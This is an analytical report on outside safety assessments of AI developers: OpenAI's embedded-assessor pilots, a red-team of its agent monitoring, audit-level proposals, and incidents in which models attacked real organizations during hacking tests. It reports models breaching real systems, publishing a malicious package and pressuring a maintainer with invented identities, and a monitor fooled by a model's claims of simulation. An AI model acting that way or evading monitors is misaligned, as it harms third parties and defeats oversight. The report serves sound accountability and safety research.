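OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, but they have not yet agreed on its scope. An earlier exercise shows how useful such an assessment could be. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the monitoring system, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's programming agents bypass security restrictions and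 act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. OpenAI was already running and expanding the system when the researchers found the weaknesses, so the exercise complemented the company's own work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team wants to know how well these tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their raw chains of thought, selected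 tests and many transcripts. It will also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

The two organizations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of deeper work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence release decisions. This second stage may matter more than the first, because even excellent tests don't make a release safer if the people who approve it ignore the results.

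Goodfire has a different kind of assignment. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and will use its own software to watch training runs, find the causes of unwanted behavior and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is supplementation. Of all the assignments, it is the most likely to replace in-house effort, because OpenAI would otherwise need more interpretability researchers of its own.

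The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company OpenAI has considered buying is still an odd choice if the aim is a disinterested assessment.

### From scope to publication

OpenAI wrote its protocols with input from the assessors. Each assessment begins with an agreement on scope, access, resources and safety arrangements. Apollo's access covers the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it makes OpenAI look bad. Transluce can request more access during an assessment, and OpenAI decides each request. An assessor who traces a problem to a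 different training run may therefore need permission to investigate further.

The assessors work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In the summer exercise, OpenAI had someone accompany the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. These precautions are understandable, since METR also has a team inside Anthropic. The power to approve individuals is more worrying because OpenAI could use it to keep out a severe critic, although the three screening grounds Transluce lists would make this harder to justify.

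Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, and may suggest others. If an employee who is not authorized approaches Apollo, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it, meaning OpenAI formally states that it is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a certain monitor was off for one week in August. If Apollo can see that week's logs, it can check them and report what it finds. If the logs are outside its scope, it must ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not publish the engineer's account.

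This rule has some merit. Engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an informal remark doesn't. But Apollo can hardly request an attestation without revealing what it has heard. With a short list of authorized contacts, OpenAI could often guess who said it.

OpenAI reviews each assessor's report for confidential information before it is published. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders cannot test themselves.

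The full text will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access or redaction. Transluce first raises a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee, or go to the committee directly if that fails. An assessor can therefore take a dispute past the managers whose work it is criticizing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

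The protocols also cover conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and responsible disclosure periods. A cool-off period normally bars a person who has seen confidential material from taking certain work for a time. This can stop assessors from taking secrets to a rival and discourage them from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Responsible disclosure, a practice from computer security, gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

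### Apollo's right to say what is missing

OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot and refers to the permissions as "meta-transparency" rights. In its reports, Apollo can list questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

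Suppose Apollo searches the logs of internal use and finds no attempted subversion, but OpenAI has withheld the logs of two teams out of ten. If Apollo could not mention the missing logs, its finding would appear to cover the whole company rather than eight teams. The right to mention such omissions also protects unfavorable findings. If Apollo concluded that training had encouraged subversion and OpenAI removed the training records that showed it, the published conclusion would look unsupported. Apollo could then explain that OpenAI had removed its evidence.

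Outside testers at OpenAI have not always been free to describe their working conditions. The sample contract that OpenAI published in 2025 counted its own terms as confidential information, so assessors would have needed permission to discuss them. After the monitoring exercise in the summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the report, unlike in some of their previous evaluations. Transluce has negotiated rights similar to Apollo's and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

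Apollo's right to say that a redaction weakened its report gives OpenAI a reason to redact sparingly. But OpenAI's promise not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable will be hard to enforce. A damaging fact about how OpenAI trains its models will often also be a trade secret, so Apollo would struggle to show why OpenAI had redacted it.

### Three dismissals in October

A month before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

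According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during outside collaboration on safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reject this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies while the work went on, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerns an executive's email account that she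 had access to for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove her access but it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to The Information.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right. The letter is detailed, but the people who wrote it had just lost their jobs and have an interest in how the public sees them. OpenAI might have evidence about the former employees that it cannot easily publish.

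The dismissals could affect the assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak and his colleagues write that people still at OpenAI have become afraid to speak, and that nobody knows what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired. Nobody has measured this fear, and the three are not neutral. But an employee deciding what to tell Apollo would probably think of Korbak, who had been the official contact for outside investigators. The attestation rule makes speaking openly riskier, because a candid remark may reach OpenAI as a request for a formal statement.

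The list of authorized contacts may help a little, because employees on it have explicit permission to talk, which is clearer protection than the unsettled policies Korbak describes. For everyone else, the letter recommends that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The company could also promise not to punish anyone for answering an assessor honestly, which would reveal no trade secrets.

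Balesni himself was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, which is the kind of move that cool-off rules can slow down.

### How the terms compare with the September promise

The three had warned in October that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving auditors much narrower access. After the announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had turned out to be "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Balesni's account, which thezvi reprints, suggests that OpenAI had begun to interpret the promise narrowly before the three were gone, so their dismissal may not fully explain the change. He says that in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

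OpenAI promised ongoing access, but Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms Anthropic gave METR in October are noticeably closer to what both companies had pledged.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks; a longer follow-up intended |
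| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Material relevant to four claims, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague on alignment risk | Authorized staff; others only after involving OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
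| Redaction | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What readers may learn about redactions | Whether METR thinks they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's program does have an advantage, since four organizations with different methods are less likely to miss a problem than one. Anthropic has also given its other evaluators much less access than it gave METR, so the table compares OpenAI's program with Anthropic's most open arrangement.

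Critics object most to the limits on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She values those conversations because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. Slack could help in the same way, because a manager's request to skip a test to meet a deadline would be more likely to appear in a message than in a safety case. Slack also contains trade secrets and personal matters that assessors do not need, which is a reason to exclude some channels but hardly all of them.

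Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine contrasts the agreed terms with METR's October proposal, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

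The most serious gap is that none of the four assessments, as thezvi notes, is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. Apollo may establish that a model did not scheme, and Transluce that a test was sound, but neither is asked to find out whether OpenAI postponed a release when its safety framework required it to. Transluce's follow-up would come closest, if OpenAI does show it how test results affect release decisions.

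OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. That description is fair as far as it goes, because few outsiders have been able to study a frontier training run from within. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse for the narrow terms, because Anthropic gave METR broader terms when it had no standards to work from either.

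Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. The pilot followed that design but did not give Apollo the employee-equivalent access it had called for, and Apollo describes the pilot as a first step toward broader rights.

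OpenAI also calls the program a first phase. But it presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi takes its silence about Altman's September promise as a sign of retreat. Better evidence will come in early 2027, when OpenAI has to decide how much more to show Transluce and whether to agree with METR on the wider monitoring assessment.

### California's lawsuit

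California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." California still has to prove these accusations, and the number 80 depends on what the state counts as an incident.

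The case does not depend on what the assessors find, because the state is suing over things that it says have already gone wrong, and the assessors will mostly study models, training and tests. A court can also order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath, which no assessor can do. OpenAI's right to redact an assessor's report would not excuse it from complying, although a judge might keep trade secrets out of the public record. OpenAI may cite the assessors as proof that it takes safety seriously, but it signed these agreements four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

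## Incidents in tests run by outside evaluators

Embedded assessors work on a developer's premises, while many other outside tests run on the tester's own computers, where a mistake can harm people unconnected to the tester or the developer. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But in the same summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests in a contractor's environment. The UK's AISI also reported an incident in its own testing.

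### Tests without the usual safeguards

The contractor was Irregular, an Israeli startup that investors valued at $450 million in 2025, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Irregular builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must find a piece of secret information on another machine. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

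For these tests, developers switch off the filters that normally stop customers from using a model for hacking, because the filters would also block the tests. When Anthropic later ran its filters over three of the incidents, they triggered soon after processing the instructions. With the filters off, containment depends mostly on the test environment and on whoever is watching it.

Irregular's environment should have had no internet connection, and Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had none. In fact the connection was open. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described what followed:

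- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database of the company's production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it before the library removed it, and through one of them the model got into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

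Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed the activity.

### How Anthropic found the fourth incident

Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It relied on AI agents to search that quickly.

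The search left out the set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, which nobody at Anthropic had noticed for about seven months. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic seems to have made its mistake when choosing which transcripts to check, so scanning the same 141,000 again would not have exposed it. METR had not yet found anything itself. Its request helped because Anthropic had to assemble the records for someone else, a different task from searching them for problems, and doing so revealed the gap.

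Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. These included many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. METR's request led Anthropic to do much more of its own checking, as a complementary outside check should.

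The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic separately tested whether an existing monitor, also built on Claude, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer in the large scan could have made the same mistake. The scan did find the four known incidents again, but that was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan.

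METR may be able to settle some of this. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR's investigation was under way.

### One contractor, several developers

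Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and found and used credentials to operate the site.

Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular also lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro, but in early August only the other three developers had announced breaches.

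In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular's spokesperson called the Meta case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and describes the later disclosures as not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three July incidents came from a different fictional scenario.

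Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular had some reason to be brief, since its customers were making their own disclosures. But it gave readers little basis for trusting its own systems, even though its business is to tell others how far they can trust an AI system.

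A mistake by a tester that works for several developers can affect all of them. Developers cannot easily spread this risk across different testers, because few organizations can run advanced tests of this kind. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) names only Irregular, METR and Apollo Research, citing CNBC. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing to work with Irregular while they investigated.

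### Who was responsible for what

In Anthropic's case, the published accounts are detailed enough to separate the tasks.

| Task | Who did it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test environment | Irregular | The internet connection was open, and one fictional target had a real company's name |
| Supplying the model without its usual filters | Anthropic | It relied largely on the environment to contain the model |
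| Instructing the model | Anthropic | The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access and did not limit where the model could look |
| Watching the runs | Both could have | Neither noticed the attacks |
| Training the model | Anthropic | The models kept attacking despite signs that the targets were real |

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the choice of name and said it wanted a clearer process for agreeing with customers on how each test is set up. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures" (Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026)).

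The failure to watch the runs is the most relevant to whether outside checks replace in-house work. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all." It had watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

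Anthropic was therefore watching least closely where another company was running the test. That may not have been because Irregular was there, but the effect was the same. Irregular said that harmful runs are hard to spot because every log of a hacking test is full of attacks, but Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that spotting them was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing.

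### The partner's mistake and the model's conduct

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it also criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." In a letter to Congress, the company again blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to the commentator Zvi, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled it better.

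By August 31, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems in addition to the security failure. One was biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

Anthropic had changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through an incident and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much as before when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added hints that nobody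 had authorized the attack. The internal research model's decision to stop had given Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July, but the model continued attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also found that one of its decisions, in which Irregular had no part, probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises meant to teach it boundaries, such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that dropping the exercises was a mistake.

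The partner's mistake still contributed to the incidents, and Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environment had been isolated. A model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat what it finds as simulated, and these models had been assigned to attack. But the open connection explains only how they could reach real targets. Their training and reasoning help explain why they attacked those targets, so a developer that blames only the connection will secure the network without changing the model.

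In its first public statement, Meta said only that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently let the model onto the internet. Meta was still investigating and may have had more to say later. OpenAI also pointed to Irregular's configuration, but added that recent models' growing capabilities had contributed. Irregular argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could easily exploit the site. That argument is about models' ability, not their willingness, which was the subject of Anthropic's experiments.

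In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether its staff had watched the runs live, when it had notified the victim, and whether the test's design had encouraged the behavior. Putting these questions to the developer seems right. The EU's judges held that PIP remained primarily responsible for its implants regardless of what its certifier had missed, and the case for holding a developer responsible for its model's conduct is similar. Irregular's position is in one respect worse than TÜV's, because its own error helped create the danger, while TÜV failed to notice one that PIP had created.

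### The UK institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models between July 25 and 28. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so they could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations without AISI's approval. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

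AISI had no monitoring specifically for the test, but its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, and its staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. An error in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

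The figures are some evidence that the model matters as well as the environment. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The gap between the two models may partly reflect what other agents had left online when each model ran.

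AISI has no commercial reason to cut corners, but it still made some of the same mistakes as Irregular and Anthropic. Its disclosure was much better than Irregular's because it named the models, counted the actions and described its own errors. It also planned an independent review by METR. But it was slower to inform OpenAI, which says it heard on August 3, six days after AISI stopped the tests.

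### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them once it had new conditions in place. It asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to them:

- Run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
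- Check that the exercise has a solution, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
- Tell the model what it may and may not touch, as an instruction rather than a description of the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. On August 4, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. AISI now requires a positive justification for internet access and is building live monitoring.

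These are sensible precautions, and most would have helped in July. But OpenAI's own agents escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so sealing the environment is not enough alone. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that the field probably needs new best practices as well as better use of the old ones.

The precautions can also make tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it would be in criminal hands. Irregular makes this argument in its own defense, but AISI allowed internet access for much the same reason. For unreleased models, Anthropic will decide with the evaluator, case by case, whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted limits. This gives Anthropic a say in how realistic an independent test of its own model can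 be.

Time is another difficulty. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. Anthropic would like testers to probe their environments at length before they begin, which is hardly possible on that schedule. If developers want better containment, they will have to give testers more time or pay for environments that are ready in advance. Otherwise, small nonprofits may be unable to meet the conditions, leaving developers with even fewer outsiders to choose from.

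Better containment can also go with more access. A tester who has to monitor a model's reasoning needs to see that reasoning, which developers do not routinely show outsiders. A tester who can reliably stop a run can also ask for more freedom during it. But developers could cite safety to keep testers out, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a genuine concern from an excuse. ITPro has since carried a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Whatever the reason, AISI evidently could not insist on being included.

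## Proposals for a common audit standard

Outside assessors of AI companies have mostly worked under one-off contracts, each with its own terms for access, duration and publication. A reader told that a model was "independently assessed" can't tell whether the assessors had a week of chat access or three months with internal records. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale for such work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They published it with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had co-founded the year before.

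AVERI's basic idea, as Fortune (2026) put it, is that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a think tank that is trying to work out how to make outside audits effective and universal. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of several developers' models. That policy allows donations from other employees, some of whom presumably own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited, although people hoping for lenient audits would be unlikely to fund it.

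### Why the proposal covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The risks they consider are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

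An audit of one model can be correct about that model and still mislead people about the company. Developers run many models at once, and an internal research version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. A change to the software around a model, such as a relaxed filter, can make the findings out of date. Safe parts can combine into something unsafe, for example when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat carries it out in small steps as an agent. A company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) poorly protected, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

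Auditors would examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. They would examine hardware because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company can't explain how its computing power was used, it may be hiding a training run, or it may not know what its own staff are doing.

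Most of the evidence auditors need is not public. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have versions of the models without safeguards, internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff. Deeper audits would also require access to the model weights and training data. To keep this material confidential, auditors could work on the company's premises or on its laptops, under contracts that penalize leaks. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Under most current arrangements, a refusal only reduces what the report covers.

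### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An audit with a high AAL could show that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level and duration | Access | What auditors check | What could go unnoticed | Confidence justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with its reasoning and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities, using the auditors' own tests; obvious gaps in safeguards and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice | No glaring problem in the system examined, if the company's statements are true |
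| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs; computing records; full safety cases; staff in several departments | Whether the company's own tests give the same results when rerun; whether staff followed the rules; whether the audited model is the one in use | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs; problems in areas not sampled | Carelessness is unlikely in the areas examined, if they are typical and the company is not actively deceiving |
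| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages and staff | Major decisions as they happen; all important safety claims; computing use, continuously | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware | The conclusion is very likely true, though a deeply suspicious party would not stake very much on it |
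| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Whether hardware and records are genuine; even fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Reliable even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat |

Audits at the first two levels can expose mistakes and sloppy work but would often miss a deliberate lie. AAL-4 draws on arms control, because Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's promises about AI. The independence rules also get stricter with each level, and from AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

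The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In December 2025, practice was well short of what Brundage and colleagues proposed. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, and few looked at how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, and thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

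The forecast for AAL-2 looks roughly right. METR's November assessment of Anthropic seems to have reached about that depth, though it covered only one question rather than the whole company. AAL-3 is still some way off. Even the six METR researchers now working inside Anthropic cannot see the models' architecture.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says its monitoring covers all internal use of its most capable model. Staff reach the model through 40 internal tools, and nobody has noticed that three of them bypass the monitor.

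At AAL-1, auditors would get a written statement of the claim and a description of the monitoring system, and could interview the person in charge of it. They might also feed the monitor some examples of bad behavior to see if it raises an alarm. They could then report that the monitor exists and works on those examples, but they would have to rely on the company's word that the claim holds in all cases.

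At AAL-2, auditors could pick ten of the 40 tools at random and compare each tool's logs with the monitor's records. They would have about a 59% chance of picking at least one of the three faulty tools. If they had time to check all 40, they would find all three, but not a 41st tool missing from the company's list.

At AAL-3, auditors could find the missing tool by comparing the total computing power the model used in a month with the amount used in monitored sessions. If the model used a million chip-hours and monitored sessions accounted for 930,000, someone would have to explain the other 70,000. A similar comparison would have exposed PIP. The auditors would also see later changes, so the finding would lapse if an engineer switched the monitor off for one team.

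All of this assumes that the computing records are genuine. At AAL-4, the chips themselves would produce records that are hard to forge, inspectors could arrive at short notice to look for machines missing from the inventory, and employees could earn a reward for reporting unaccounted-for computing power.

Even then, the auditors would have shown only that the monitor covers everything, not that it catches much. Anthropic's monitor, for example, let through almost everything Mythos 5 did. An honest audit report would have to treat coverage and detection as separate claims.

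### Checking a company against its own safety framework

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an outside reviewer would assess only whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. If the framework requires a model to pass certain tests before release, for example, the reviewer would check whether it did.

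Such reviews could make companies more likely to keep their promises, and could reassure people inside the company, such as its board, as well as the public. They would also cost money, expose sensitive information to one more organization, and damage a company's reputation if the result was bad. Homewood and colleagues think practices from other industries could reduce these problems. (Some reputational damage is surely desirable, because a company that can't be embarrassed by a review has less reason to prepare for it.)

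They leave each company to decide six things: who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect the company's decisions, and when reviews take place. For each, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. Under the minimalist approach, a reviewer might read a few documents once a year and report privately to the board. Under the comprehensive approach, a reviewer might question staff, inspect systems before every major release and publish the result.

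A compliance review doesn't require agreement on what safe AI is, because it holds a company to the standard the company has already written. It would also cover what OpenAI's embedded assessors leave out. But a company with a weak framework could pass easily while a safer company with a demanding one failed, which might lead companies to promise less. Frameworks also leave room for interpretation, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold suggests, so a reviewer would sometimes have to interpret requirements as well as check them.

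### How to report a single test

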